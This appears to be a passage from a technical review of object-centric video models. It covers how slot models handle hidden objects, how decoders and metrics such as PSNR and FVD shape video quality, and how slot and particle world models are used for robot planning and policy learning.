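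### What happens to a hidden object's slot

Slot Attention cannot leave a slot unchanged when its object is hidden. Suppose a slot holds a ball, and its shares of the attention from the two patches showing the ball are 0.8 and 0.7. A cone then covers the ball, and the slot's largest shares are now 0.02 from each of four patches on the cone. Slot Attention divides these shares by their total, so each patch gets a weight of 0.25. The update is as strong as before, but it now describes the cone. After a few such frames, the slot may retain little information about the ball.

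TSA adds a gate, a number α between 0 and 1 for each slot in each frame:

new slot = α × (proposed update) + (1 − α) × (old slot)

The same α scales the slot's weight in the decoder, so an inactive slot doesn't have to help reconstruct what is visible. The training data has no labels for when an object is hidden, so the loss penalizes active slots, which pushes the model to switch off any it doesn't need. The gate may not close fully. If α stays at 0.05, the slot's original state makes up 36% of its current state after 20 frames.

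*iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) uses the shares before Slot Attention rescales them. In the example, the largest share falls from 0.8 to 0.02, a clear sign that the ball is hidden. The model then stops updating the slot's appearance until evidence of the ball returns. It stores position separately in four numbers, which continue to change while the object is out of sight. If the cone slides away with the ball inside, a module called the walker moves the ball's estimated position with the cone. The walker is trained only on where the object reappears. Like TSA, iSEE reconstructs features rather than frames, but its separate position variable brings back part of AIR's design.

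### Does the same slot get the object back?

Paudel and colleagues tested iSEE on LA-CATER, a set of rendered videos in which cones cover a target object and sometimes carry it off. With a fixed camera, they could score 183 reappearances of the target. With iSEE, the target returned to its own slot after 86% of occlusions, compared with 32% for SlotContrast. A random choice among the 11 slots would be right about 9% of the time, so SlotContrast does retain some identity information, but too little to rely on. While the target was hidden, iSEE located it almost as accurately as the best tracker trained with labels.

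Results on LA-CATER are the most direct evidence that a model can learn to recognise returning objects without labels, though the test is fairly easy. The target is a gold object unlike anything else in the scene, so a model can identify it by appearance alone.

On OVIS, Nguyen and colleagues grouped objects by how long they disappeared. The figures are IDF1 scores from a single training run.

| Time out of sight | SlotContrast | SmoothSA | TSA |
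|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.389 |
| 1–10 frames | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.316 |
| 11–20 frames | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.298 |
| More than 20 frames | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.220 |

TSA scores 43% lower on objects that vanish for the longest than on objects that never disappear, so long absences still hurt its performance considerably. But TSA also has a very large lead over other models on objects that never disappear, which remembering hidden objects cannot explain. The penalty on active slots probably also keeps the model from splitting visible objects. Nguyen and colleagues observed in example clips that TSA kept animals and people whole when other models broke them up.

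### Surprise when an object fails to return

Developmental psychologists test whether infants expect hidden objects to persist by showing them impossible events and measuring their surprise. With models, researchers measure prediction error instead of surprise. *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (2023) used this test on a slot model called Loci-Looped. Two objects pass behind a screen, and in 11 of the videos only one comes out. The model's prediction error was significantly higher in these videos than in those where both reappeared. Loci-Looped also tended to represent the missing object as still behind the screen until the screen fell over, although it had never been trained on objects that vanish permanently.

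The result is good evidence that Loci-Looped predicts that objects persist, but it doesn't test identity, because a model could predict that two objects will emerge without tracking which is which. Loci-Looped also had some help from a clean image of the background, which Paudel and colleagues point out it needs.

*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) objects more broadly that such tests usually add up the error over large areas or long stretches of video, so a high total may come from something other than the impossible event. This is less of a problem for Loci-Looped, which computes its error for each slot. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) notes that ADEPT, an earlier model often cited in this area, is built to maintain its object states through occlusion rather than learning to do so. A pass from such a model shows that its design works, but is little evidence of what can be learned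 from video.

### Encoder, memory or training signal?

Models can now track an object that stays in view largely by matching it from one frame to the next. When Li and colleagues replaced SlotContrast's learned predictor with a copy of the previous slots, its whole-video ARI on YouTube-VIS rose from 0.321 to 0.330. They then built a model that finds objects independently in each frame and matches them to the previous frame's slots by similarity, using no learned temporal parameters. It beat SlotContrast on MOVi-E, with an FG-ARI of 0.76 against 0.69, and came close on YouTube-VIS. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot recover an object's identity after the object has been hidden.

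The predictor matters in some designs. When Sabri and colleagues removed it from a version of VideoSAUR that used their decoder, ARI fell from 0.81 to 0.49.

The encoder was a serious weakness in 2020, as results on texVMDS showed. With pretrained features, it is less often the cause of errors, since SlotContrast and the frame-by-frame model segmented single images equally well and differed only in consistency across frames.

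The evidence suggests that models lose track of hidden objects mainly because of failures of memory. On OVIS, TSA had a HOTA of 0.07 without its two gates, 0.08 with only the decoder gated, 0.21 with only the slot update gated, and 0.39 with both. These are single runs, but the differences are large. iSEE protects a hidden object's appearance with a rule that has no learned parameters and operates only after training, so the slots must already have contained enough information to recognise the object.

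The training signal explains why models don't learn to protect this memory on their own. Reconstruction rewards a slot for describing what is visible now, and SlotContrast's extra loss compares only neighbouring frames. Without the penalty on active slots, TSA's gates stayed open and its HOTA fell back to 0.08. Longer clips alone are not enough. SlotContrast normally trains on four-frame clips, and Paudel and colleagues trained it on eight-frame clips so that each could include more disappearances and returns. It still recovered only 32% of the returning objects.

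Identical objects, which SemanticSlots can confuse, remain the hardest case. When two matching balls roll behind the same screen, a model can't tell them apart by stored appearance and must predict where and when each should come out. A dynamics module should therefore matter most for identity here. Neither the LA-CATER result nor the OVIS scores isolate this case.

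## Turning objects back into video, and how good the video is

An object-centric model draws a frame by combining separate object latents into one picture. How it combines them largely determines which errors appear. Some decoders blur objects, others distort them, and the strongest can draw a convincing frame from latents that don't correspond to objects. The usual image scores reflect only some of these errors.

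### Layering patches by depth

SCALOR, G-SWM and the particle models draw each object as a small patch with a mask, then layer the patches over a background. In the Latent Particle World Model (LPWM), Daniel and colleagues compute each pixel as

pixel = Σᵢ wᵢ αᵢ cᵢ + (1 − Σᵢ wᵢ αᵢ) b

Here cᵢ is the colour that particle i gives the pixel, and b is the background colour. The opacity αᵢ is the particle's mask value times its transparency. The depth weight wᵢ is αᵢ / (1 + e^depth), rescaled so that the weights sum to 1.

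This works well where masks are solid, but less so at soft edges. Suppose a red cube at depth −5 stands in front of a blue cube at depth 5, on a white table. At a pixel on the red cube's edge, the red cube's opacity is 0.5 and the blue cube's is 1, so the pixel should be half red and half blue. The formula instead makes it about 49% red, 49% white and 1% blue, which leaves a pale outline between the cubes. Sharper masks shrink the outline, so training encourages them. If the depths are in the wrong order, the blue cube covers the red one.

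### Mixing full-sized pictures

SAVi decodes each slot k into a full-sized picture yₖ and a score aₖ for every pixel. It turns the scores into masks that add up to 1, then mixes the pictures:

x̂ = Σₖ mₖ yₖ, with mₖ = exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

If two slots have scores of 2 and 0 at a pixel, they contribute 88% and 12% of its colour. Equal scores produce an average of the two colours, so uncertain boundaries look blurred. SAVi has no depth variable, and its decoder computes each slot's scores without information about the other slots, so each slot has to encode something like depth for the nearer object to get the higher score.

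Most of the blur, however, comes from training the decoder on squared error when the slots leave out detail. Suppose a shirt has black stripes (0) and white stripes (1) of equal width, and its slot records that there are stripes but not where they begin. If the decoder guesses between the two possible positions, its squared error per pixel is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, or 0.5 on average. Plain grey (0.5) always has an error of 0.25, so training favours grey.

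A larger decoder of the same kind doesn't solve this. *Simple Unsupervised Object-Centric Learning for Complex and Naturalistic Videos* (Singh, Wu and Ahn, 2022) tests SAVi with a more flexible convolutional decoder on five sets of textured clips. Segmentation improved slightly at best, and the model still split the frames into fixed patches instead of objects.

### Predicting the picture piece by piece

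Singh and colleagues replaced SAVi's decoder with a transformer and called the result STEVE. A separate network first turns each 4-by-4-pixel patch into a token, an entry from a learned vocabulary of patches. A frame of 128 by 128 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, which the transformer predicts in order:

p(tokens|slots) = Πₗ p(tokenₗ | slots, token₁ … tokenₗ₋₁)

For the striped shirt, the transformer can give "black" and "white" a probability of one half each. Once it has picked one, the earlier tokens determine where the other stripes go, so it doesn't need to output grey.

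STEVE found objects in much harder videos than SAVi could handle. Trained without labels or motion data, it reached an FG-ARI of 0.48 on MOVi-D and 0.52 on MOVi-E, compared with 0.19 and 0.03 for SAVi trained on optical flow. It also scored about twice as high as earlier models on traffic footage and three times as high on aquarium footage.

STEVE's pictures were less impressive. *SlotDiffusion* (2023) reports that its decoder distorted objects and lost their surface textures, and attributes this to flattening the image into a sequence and to errors building up. The transformer trains by teacher forcing, so it never learns to recover from its own wrong tokens. If each of the 1,024 tokens had a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole frame would be right only about 36% of the time.

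### Drawing by removing noise

SlotDiffusion keeps SAVi's method of finding slots but uses a diffusion model as the decoder. An autoencoder first compresses the frame into a smaller grid of features, z. Training then mixes z with random noise ε and asks a network to estimate the noise:

noisy z = √ᾱ z + √(1 − ᾱ) ε

loss = ‖ε − estimate(noisy z, slots)‖²

The constant ᾱ sets the amount of noise. At ᾱ = 0.64, for example, the network receives 0.8z + 0.6ε. The network uses attention over all the slots to estimate z. SlotDiffusion generates a frame by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, so later steps can correct errors from earlier ones.

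The diffusion decoder generates sharp stripes on the shirt, but it may put them in the wrong place. It also decodes each frame from that frame's slots alone, so details missing from the slots could change between frames even if the slots stay the same.

### Good pictures from poor slots

A mixture decoder draws each slot separately, so it has difficulty with a slot that describes half a dog and half a chair. A transformer or diffusion decoder uses all the slots at once and can combine the dog's head from one slot with its legs from another. STEVE's transformer can also predict many tokens from their neighbours. The frame can therefore look good even if no slot matches an object, so training does less to make the encoder separate objects cleanly.

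Two results suggest that this happens in practice. In SlotDiffusion, more denoising steps improved the pictures but made the segmentation worse, so the model uses 1,000 steps as a compromise. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) compared STEVE with VideoSAUR on a simulated hopping robot. STEVE had trouble isolating the main object, and a control policy that relied on its slots did not work. This was a single task, so it doesn't show that STEVE's slots are poor in general.

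To check whether STEVE's slots match objects, Singh and colleagues froze the slots and trained a simple mixture decoder to redraw the frames from them. This decoder can produce accurate masks only if each slot already describes one object. On every textured dataset, its masks were better than those of SAVi and OP3. This is good evidence that slots can match objects without being trained with a weak decoder, which many researchers had thought necessary. But with a strong decoder, image quality alone is no longer evidence that the slots match objects.

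### What the scores reward

| Score | What it measures | What it rewards | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Probability of the real video under the model | Accurate pixels and predictable latents | Errors that affect few pixels |
| PSNR | Squared pixel error, in decibels | Matching brightness at every pixel | Blur, and small objects in the wrong place |
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows | Local structure in the right place | Much the same errors as PSNR |
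| LPIPS | Differences in a pretrained network's features | Sharp, realistic texture | Wrong physics that changes little of the picture |
| FVD | Statistics of two sets of videos | Realistic and varied videos | Whether a prediction fits its own clip |

For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is 10 log₁₀(1 / mean squared error), so a tenfold drop in squared error adds 10 decibels. Suppose a ball covers 80 pixels of a 128-by-128 frame and differs from the table by 0.3 in brightness. If the model sends it the wrong way after a collision, 160 pixels are wrong and the PSNR is 30.6. A frame with the correct collision that is too bright by 0.03 everywhere has a PSNR of 30.5. A serious physical error and a slight change in brightness can therefore have almost the same PSNR.

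FVD passes real and generated videos through a network trained to recognise actions, then compares the means and covariances of the features:

FVD = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr( Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½ )

For a single feature, FVD is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the feature is −1 when a gripper turns left and +1 when it turns right, and real grippers turn each way half the time. A model that always turns left scores 2, and one that always predicts a blurred average scores 1. A model that picks a direction at random scores 0, although half its predictions differ from the recorded clips. That score is reasonable when both directions are possible, but the model would score the same if the opening frames determined the direction, as they determine the outcome of most ball collisions.

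FVD is also surprisingly insensitive to flicker. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) warped real videos. Videos with a mild warp that stayed the same throughout each clip scored 317.10. Videos with slightly weaker warps that changed from frame to frame flickered obviously, yet got a better (lower) score of 310.52. According to *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026), using features from a different network, VideoMAE-v2, makes the score more sensitive to flicker.

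Of these scores, only likelihood can change when two objects swap identities but the drawn frames stay the same. But a scene-centric model has no object latents to swap, so comparing its likelihood with an object-centric model's doesn't test whether objects keep their identities.

### Claim one: good reconstruction

Claims about reconstruction, prediction and free generation each need their own evidence, and reconstruction is the easiest to support.

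When Daniel and colleagues trained LPWM's encoder and decoder on single images from OBJ3D, the reconstructions had a PSNR of 43.9 and an LPIPS of 0.011. The full model's predictions over 44 frames of OBJ3D video had a PSNR of 31.5 and an LPIPS of 0.081. The 12.4-decibel difference in PSNR means the predictions had roughly 17 times as much squared error, so most of their error probably comes from predicting the dynamics rather than from decoding the objects into pixels.

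Likelihood measures both reconstruction and prediction. Jiang and colleagues used it to compare SCALOR with two scene-centric models on the footage of Grand Central Station. SCALOR's negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 28.30, against 27.59 for a sequential variational autoencoder and 27.79 for a VRNN. They call these results comparable, which seems fair, although SCALOR's was the worst of the three. SQAIR had beaten a VRNN on moving digits, so separate object latents evidently helped the fit when the scene was two clean shapes on black, but not when it was a crowded station.

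### Claim two: good prediction from given frames

Wu and colleagues compared SlotFormer with models that predict whole-frame features or patch tokens. *SlotDiffusion* later reported a similar comparison on Physion, using SlotFormer's dynamics module with two kinds of slots.

| What the model predicts | OBJ3D: PSNR | LPIPS | Physion: squared error | LPIPS | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-frame features (PredRNN) | 33.68 | 0.12 | 286.3 | 0.38 | 756.7 |
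| Patch tokens (VQFormer) | 30.71 | 0.11 | 619.0 | 0.33 | 694.5 |
| SAVi's slots | 32.40 | 0.08 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| STEVE's slots | n/a | n/a | 832.0 | 0.43 | 930.6 |
| SlotDiffusion's slots | n/a | n/a | 477.7 | 0.26 | 582.2 |

PredRNN has the best pixel scores on both datasets, although Wu and colleagues show that it blurs objects on OBJ3D. VQFormer's frames are sharp, but its objects change colour and move wrongly. Wu and colleagues conclude that a strong decoder is not enough for a model to learn dynamics.

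The Physion results support the same conclusion. Replacing STEVE's slots with SlotDiffusion's improved video quality far more than physical prediction. FVD fell by more than a third, but accuracy at predicting whether two objects would touch rose only from 67.1% to 69.7%, and most of that gain was already present before the rollout.

Blur can raise FG-ARI, a score for object masks that excludes background pixels. On CLEVRER, a version of SAVi with a recurrent dynamics module had the highest FG-ARI, 0.64, because its masks spread into the background. Its masks overlapped the true ones by only 18%, compared with 30% for SlotFormer.

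In 2026, Daniel and colleagues tested more directly whether representing video as objects helps. They compared LPWM with a baseline that had the same architecture and number of parameters but used a fixed grid of patches instead of particles. Each patch had more latent numbers than a particle, to make up for the missing structure. Both models sampled their own latent actions, and on LanguageTable and Bridge they also received written instructions.

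| Dataset | Frames given | Frames predicted | FVD, LPWM | FVD, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketchy | 6 | 44 | 85.45 | 140.06 |
| BAIR, 128 pixels | 1 | 15 | 163.91 | 164.41 |
| *Super Mario Bros.* | 6 | 34 | 195.95 | 277.41 |
| LanguageTable | 1 | 15 | 15.96 | 26.78 |
| Bridge | 1 | 29 | 47.78 | 146.85 |

This is the best evidence that separating objects can improve generated video, because the two models differ in little else. The improvement is large on Bridge and Sketchy, but the models are nearly tied on BAIR and on two simulated datasets without random events, OBJ3D and PHYRE. On OBJ3D, PSNR was 31.45 for particles and 31.44 for patches.

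The fairest PSNR comparison gives both models recorded robot commands instead of latent actions inferred from the real future frames. In this test, LPWM scored 27.1 decibels on Sketchy and the patch model scored 25.3. On LanguageTable, LPWM scored 29.5 and the patch model scored 29.3.

Comparisons with older models need more caution. Villar-Corrales and Behnke reported an LPIPS of 0.063 for PlaySlot on Sketchy, but in Daniel and colleagues' tests, PlaySlot scored 0.275 and LPWM 0.070. Villar-Corrales and Behnke predicted 15 frames, while Daniel and colleagues predicted 44 and had to adapt PlaySlot to larger images. LPWM's training on VGG features probably also helps its LPIPS, while PlaySlot's training used squared pixel error.

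On a standard version of BAIR with frames of 64 by 64 pixels, LPWM's FVD was 89.4. Of the 14 other video models that Daniel and colleagues list, published between 2019 and 2024, seven did better, with scores as low as 62, and seven did worse. That is respectable for a model with about 100 million parameters, but it doesn't put LPWM ahead of the scene-centric models.

LPWM's FVD scores of 89.4 at 64 pixels and 163.91 at 128 are not directly comparable. Smaller frames contain less fine texture, so a model has less to get wrong, and the feature network responds differently to them. The two tests also use different versions of the recordings, with 256 test clips at the lower resolution and 128 at the higher one. The number of clips affects the result because FVD estimates its means and covariances from them. A fair comparison needs the same resolution, clips, number of samples and number of predicted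 frames.

### Claim three: good video from nothing

When SCALOR generates a whole video, it also has to sample the objects in the first frame from its prior. Jiang and colleagues gave each of the 64 grid cells a 20% chance of producing an object, which gives about 13 objects on average. The background looked reasonable, but many of the objects were only fragments.

Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations. In the training clips, new objects mostly enter at the edge of the frame, so the latents for newly discovered objects often describe partial views. The appearance prior is also a single Gaussian, which poorly fits a set of distinct shapes. The fragments grew into complete objects over the following frames because the propagation prior had learned what objects look like once they are in view.

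SCALOR did better when it continued an existing video. Given five frames of synthetic video, it continued the objects' paths and the moving background fairly consistently for five more. On the station footage, the generated pedestrians kept walking in plausible directions, but their outlines changed shape.

SlotDiffusion composes new scenes without a prior over slots. The researchers grouped the slots from training images into clusters, such as objects of one shape or backgrounds, and decoded slots from different clusters together. They rejected combinations whose masks overlapped too much. The results looked better than those from earlier slot models and showed that slots from different images can be combined in one scene. But every slot comes from a real image, so the method can't create new objects.

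Neither DDLP nor LPWM demonstrates strong video generation from scratch. DDLP needs a separate diffusion model for its opening frames. All of LPWM's published video tests start from at least one real frame, so its FVD scores measure only how well it continues an existing scene.

### Beside large video generators

Object-centric models are far behind general video generators. In early 2024, OpenAI's Sora could already turn written descriptions of many kinds of scenes into video up to a minute long, at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. A Sora frame has about 127 times as many pixels as one of LPWM's. In its longest video tests, LPWM predicts 44 frames, and it must be trained separately for each type of scene, such as one robot's workspace or one game.

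Daniel and colleagues argue that object-centric models need much less compute than large generators, which take thousands of GPU hours to train and are slow to run. That holds for LPWM's smaller versions, but the longest training runs for its largest ones also add up to about 2,700 GPU hours. No published test compares LPWM with a current large generator on the same clips, so there is no direct measure of how much quality is lost by using less compute.

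Some researchers are now adding slots to the diffusion methods that large generators use, as *SlotMemory* (2026) does for long videos. A generator based on attention can store information from earlier frames and look it up later. SlotMemory uses slots only to find the stored information that belongs to a particular object. The information stays in the generator's format, so the pictures don't have to pass through a few small vectors. Such a model may produce better video than SlotDiffusion, but its slots don't hold a complete description of the scene that a program could edit or run forward.

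*SlotDiT* (Plepi and Behnke, 2026) uses diffusion to model the dynamics rather than to draw the frames. It extracts slots from one image, then generates the slots of future frames by removing noise from them, guided by a written instruction. During training, each frame has its own noise level, so the model learns to denoise future frames using clean earlier ones. A convolutional decoder can draw the frames from the generated slots.

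Plepi and Behnke trained the same diffusion transformer on slots, on the compressed image grids that most video generators use, and on features from a pretrained vision network. They tested all three versions on four datasets of simulated and real robot videos. Videos generated from the compressed grids often had better perceptual scores, perhaps because the decoder in SlotDiT, the slot version, is still trained on squared error. But videos generated from slots showed the robot completing the instructed task more often on all four datasets.

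## Planning and control with object models

To control a robot, a model has to predict the results of different actions well enough to choose between them. Researchers use learned models for this in two main ways. They either search for good actions with a planner while the robot is working, or use the model's rollouts in advance to train a policy, a network that turns the current state directly into an action.

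### Searching for actions

In model predictive control (MPC), a planner starts from the current frame and, usually, an image of the goal. It proposes many sequences of actions, uses the model to predict where each one leads, and scores each prediction, for example by the distance between the predicted final state and the goal. It then carries out the beginning of the best sequence, observes a new frame and plans again.

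Planners differ in how they search. The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples action sequences at random, keeps the best and samples again near those. Nazirjonov and colleagues sampled 300 sequences per round, kept the best 30 and ran 30 rounds, so one plan took 9,000 rollouts. Because the model is a neural network, a planner can also compute how each action affects the objective and improve a single sequence by gradient descent. When few actions are possible, as in many games, Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures and mostly explores the promising branches.

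Object latents change what the cost compares. A scene-centric planner measures the distance between two descriptions of the whole scene. A slot-based planner can compare object with object:

J = min_π (1/K) Σₖ ‖ẑₖ − g_π(k)‖²

Here ẑₖ is a predicted slot, the g are the goal image's slots, and π pairs predicted slots with goal slots. The pairing matters because an encoder may put the same object in different slots in the two images. Suppose each slot holds only a position, and both the prediction and the goal have a cube at 0.2 and a gripper at 0.8. If the goal's slots are in the opposite order, comparing slots by index gives a cost of 0.36, while the best pairing gives 0. Real slots also encode appearance, so pairing a cube with a gripper raises the cost.

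OP3 used a looser rule that matches each goal object with the nearest predicted object and adds up the distances. One predicted red block can therefore match two red blocks in the goal.

### Training a policy on rollouts

A policy usually learns from a reward, a number that measures success at the task, so the model has to predict rewards as well as states. An actor network chooses actions during the rollouts, and a critic network estimates how much reward is still to come. Both learn from predicted states, so the robot needs only enough real experience to train the model. The trained policy acts without search, but it is limited to the task it learned, while a planner can be given a new goal image.

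With object latents, the actor and critic receive a set of vectors and can use attention to compare them. This should help with an instruction such as "touch the block whose colour differs from the others", which mainly requires comparing objects. A network that receives one vector for the whole scene must first identify which numbers describe which block.

### Billiards and block towers

Kossen and colleagues tested STOVE as a simulator for tree search in a billiards game. The agent moves one ball in any of eight directions or keeps it still, and loses a point whenever that ball hits another. STOVE took the action as an extra input and learned to predict the penalty. The researchers collected 50,000 samples of random play, then alternated between playing with the planner and retraining the model, up to 130,000 samples in total.

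By then, the planner was playing better than PPO, a standard algorithm that learns a policy from real experience without a model. PPO overtook it after about 1.5 million steps and finished slightly ahead after about 4 million, roughly 30 times as much experience. Tree search with STOVE did almost as well as tree search with the real game, so errors in the model reduced performance only slightly. Kossen and colleagues did not include a planner with a scene-centric model, so the result favours planning with a model over learning without one but does not show how much representing objects contributed.

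Veerapaneni and colleagues trained OP3, an object model, to predict what happens when a block drops onto a simulated scene with up to five objects. They then used it to build structures of up to nine blocks, given a picture of the goal. OP3 succeeded on 82% of the structures, compared with 76% for O2P2, an object model that receives the true object masks, and 24% for SAVP, a video prediction model without separate objects.

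In a harder version, the blocks were already on the table, and the planner had to choose what to pick up and where to put it.

| Blocks | SAVP | OP3, choosing a point to grasp | OP3, choosing an object to grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 73% | 91% |
| 2 | 28% | 55% | 80% |
| 3 | 28% | 41% | 55% |

Using objects helped with both prediction and search. OP3's predictions led to better plans than SAVP's even when planning with both models used a search over points. Searching over objects improved the plans further, because a randomly chosen point usually misses every block. The actions were complete pick-and-place movements, though, so planning with OP3 did not involve controlling the arm's motion.

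### SOLD: finding the odd one out

In *SOLD*, Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2025) trained a policy entirely on 15-step rollouts from a slot model. They first trained SAVi on random robot movements. Then, as the robot gathered experience, they trained a version of OCVP that takes actions as input, along with a reward predictor, an actor and a critic.

The SOLD paper compared its method with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two leading algorithms that learn a world model without separating objects. The target was the red or reddest object in four simulated tasks and the odd one out in four others. The table gives average success rates.

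| Target | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD without object latents | SOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or reddest | 81.7% | 84.2% | 55.1% | 89.4% |
| Odd one out | 33.1% | 17.3% | 6.9% | 74.6% |

SOLD more than doubled the best competing score on the odd-one-out tasks. Its smaller lead on the other tasks comes from reaching, because DreamerV3 was better at pushing a red block (97% against SOLD's 83%) and picking one up (97% against 86%). Slots seem to have helped the policy choose the right object more than handle it.

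The version without object latents is a weak test of whether they help. It did far worse than DreamerV3 on both sets of tasks, so replacing the slot encoder with an ordinary convolutional one probably damaged more than the separation into objects. The comparison with DreamerV3 is more informative, although DreamerV3 also uses a different dynamics model.

The actor can attend to slots from earlier frames, which partly makes up for the slots' poor memory of hidden objects. In one example, the actor still attended to a red sphere marking the goal 15 steps after the sphere was last visible. Mosbach and colleagues also had to keep training SAVi while the policy improved. Random movements rarely lift a block, so a frozen SAVi had been trained on hardly any examples of blocks in the air, and the target dissolved in its reconstructions as the arm raised it.

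### Where contact breaks the policy

Particles represent position separately from appearance, which ought to make them a good basis for control. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding actions and rewards to DDLP and training an actor and critic on its rollouts. The resulting model, DLPWM, reconstructed frames of a cube-lifting task better than DreamerV3, with an LPIPS of 0.038 against 0.050, and predicted 15 frames ahead about as accurately. Both findings held for objects with new combinations of shape and colour.

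DLPWM's policy learned to reach the cube but struggled to grasp and lift it, and it earned less reward than DreamerV3's. To find out why, the researchers examined the latents around 39 moments when the arm touched an object. The object's position, size and appearance variables began to shift in the ten frames before contact, when the arm was only close by and they should hardly have changed. This is probably because the crop around the object then also includes part of the gripper, and the encoder mixes the two. The policy would therefore receive unreliable positions when it needs precise ones to grasp the object.

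This diagnosis is plausible, but the only evidence for it is that the shifts and the failure happened at the same time, in a study with two training runs per setting. Ferraro and colleagues propose giving the policy a running average of each latent as well as its latest value, but had not yet tested this remedy. Testing it would show whether the shifts cause the failure.

Other object latents have worked for lifting. In *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) replaced the whole-image networks in EfficientZeroV2, a strong tree-search algorithm, with networks that work on slots. Their version, ObjectZero, slightly outperformed DreamerV3 at lifting a block. But it only matched the original EfficientZeroV2 on that task and on one where a robot finger must touch one object without touching the others. ObjectZero and EfficientZeroV2 share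 their search method and nearly all their settings, so comparing them isolates the effect of slots unusually well. Slots gave no clear benefit, even though ObjectZero had the advantage of slots based on pretrained DINO features in the lifting task.

OC-STORM's transformer predicts object features and whole-image features together. Vakhitov and colleagues left the model out because it relies on manually annotated object masks. Such masks are a sensible shortcut when someone can supply them, but they also mean that OC-STORM's results can't show whether objects found without labels are good enough for control.

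### Slot-MPC: planning or imitation?

In *Slot-MPC*, Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026) used slots for gradient-based planning. They trained SAVi and an action-conditioned OCVP on random robot movements without rewards. Separately, they trained a policy to imitate a small set of expert demonstrations. The policy produces an initial sequence of actions, which the planner adjusts to bring the predicted slots closer to the goal's slots.

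The main competing model without object representations was DINO-WM, which predicts a grid of pretrained DINO patch features and plans with CEM. The table gives success rates over 50 full episodes. The two harder tasks are stacking one cube on another and fitting a square nut over a peg.

| Method | Press a button | Pull a lever | Stack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
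| Without object latents | 62% | 48% | 20% | 4% |
| Imitation policy alone | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |
| Planning without the policy | 32% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling instead of gradients | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| DreamerV3 | 64% | 56% | 30% | 0% |
| DINO-WM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Slots clearly improved results on the harder tasks, with 21 successes against 10 on Stack and 11 against 2 on Square. Planning added only three successes on Stack and two on Square, which could easily be chance, and none on the easier tasks. Most of the benefit of slots therefore seems to have come through the imitation policy.

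DINO-WM's scores of zero do not fairly compare patches with slots, because DINO-WM also lacked an imitation policy and planned by sampling. Slot-MPC failed completely on Stack and Square without the policy, and reached 4% at best when it used the policy but planned by sampling. Spieler and colleagues suggest that random sequences take the model into situations far from its training data, where its predictions are poor, while gradient descent stays closer to the policy's output.

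The gain in speed is much clearer. Slot-MPC represents a frame with 512 numbers (four slots of 128), while DINO-WM uses 75,264. On the button and lever tasks, one planning step took 144 seconds with DINO-WM, 4.2 seconds with slots and sampling, and 0.42 seconds with slots and gradients. The gradient method is plausibly fast enough to use on a robot.

Daniel and colleagues also tested imitation with LPWM, their particle model, by freezing the trained model and using it to learn from demonstrations with goal images. With two and three cubes, it did worse than EC Diffuser, an imitation method that also describes the scene with particles but generates the robot's actions and the particles' motion together by diffusion. This suggests that a model trained to continue videos isn't automatically the best starting point for a policy. It is no reason to abandon particles, since both methods use them.

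### Planning without drawing frames

A planner that measures distances between slots has no use for a picture. Several models from 2026 therefore predict object latents without drawing frames.

C-JEPA takes slots from a frozen VideoSAUR encoder and trains a transformer to predict future slots. During training, it masks some slots and predicts them from the rest, which should help it learn how objects affect each other. The model also receives proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own position.

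PushT counts as solved when the T-shaped block is within about 20 degrees of its target angle and the combined position error is less than 20 pixels. C-JEPA planned well on this task despite VideoSAUR's poorly separated slots, so Nazirjonov and colleagues asked whether good slots matter for planning. They saved several checkpoints of SlotContrast during training, trained the same dynamics module on each, and used the same planner for all of them.

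Planning success rose with slot quality (correlation 0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO) and levelled off once the slots separated the objects well. Cleaner masks may not be the cause, because slots from later in training may also encode positions more accurately. In a second task, in which a robot arm moves a cube, success levelled off almost immediately. The large arm dominates both mask scores, and the cube, which matters for the task, hardly affects them. The task is also an insensitive test, since random actions succeed 48% of the time.

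Nazirjonov and colleagues then varied C-JEPA's two extra ingredients on PushT. The table gives average success over three runs.

| Slots and inputs | No slots masked | One masked | Two masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast, images only | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| SlotContrast, with proprioception | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| VideoSAUR, images only | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| VideoSAUR, with proprioception | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |

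The full C-JEPA recipe, with VideoSAUR's slots, proprioception and masking, reached 85.3%. SlotContrast's slots reached 84.7% without proprioception or masking, a difference well within the variation between runs. Masking helped only when VideoSAUR's slots were combined with proprioception, and it made results worse whenever the model had only images. This undermines the idea that masking teaches a model about interactions. More likely, the model learned to fill in the masked slots from the robot's measurements.

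### When the scene changes

A common argument for object models is that they should cope better with unfamiliar scenes. Nazirjonov and colleagues compared their SlotContrast-based model with DINO-WM and with LeWM, which describes each frame by a single vector and learns its encoder from scratch. They trained each model on scenes with one appearance and then changed one thing at a time.

When the objects in PushT changed colour, the slot model kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's dropped moderately, and LeWM's collapsed. All three did poorly with a new background colour, LeWM worst of all. In the cube task, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their original scores under every change, but LeWM fell almost to the level of random actions when the background or camera angle changed.

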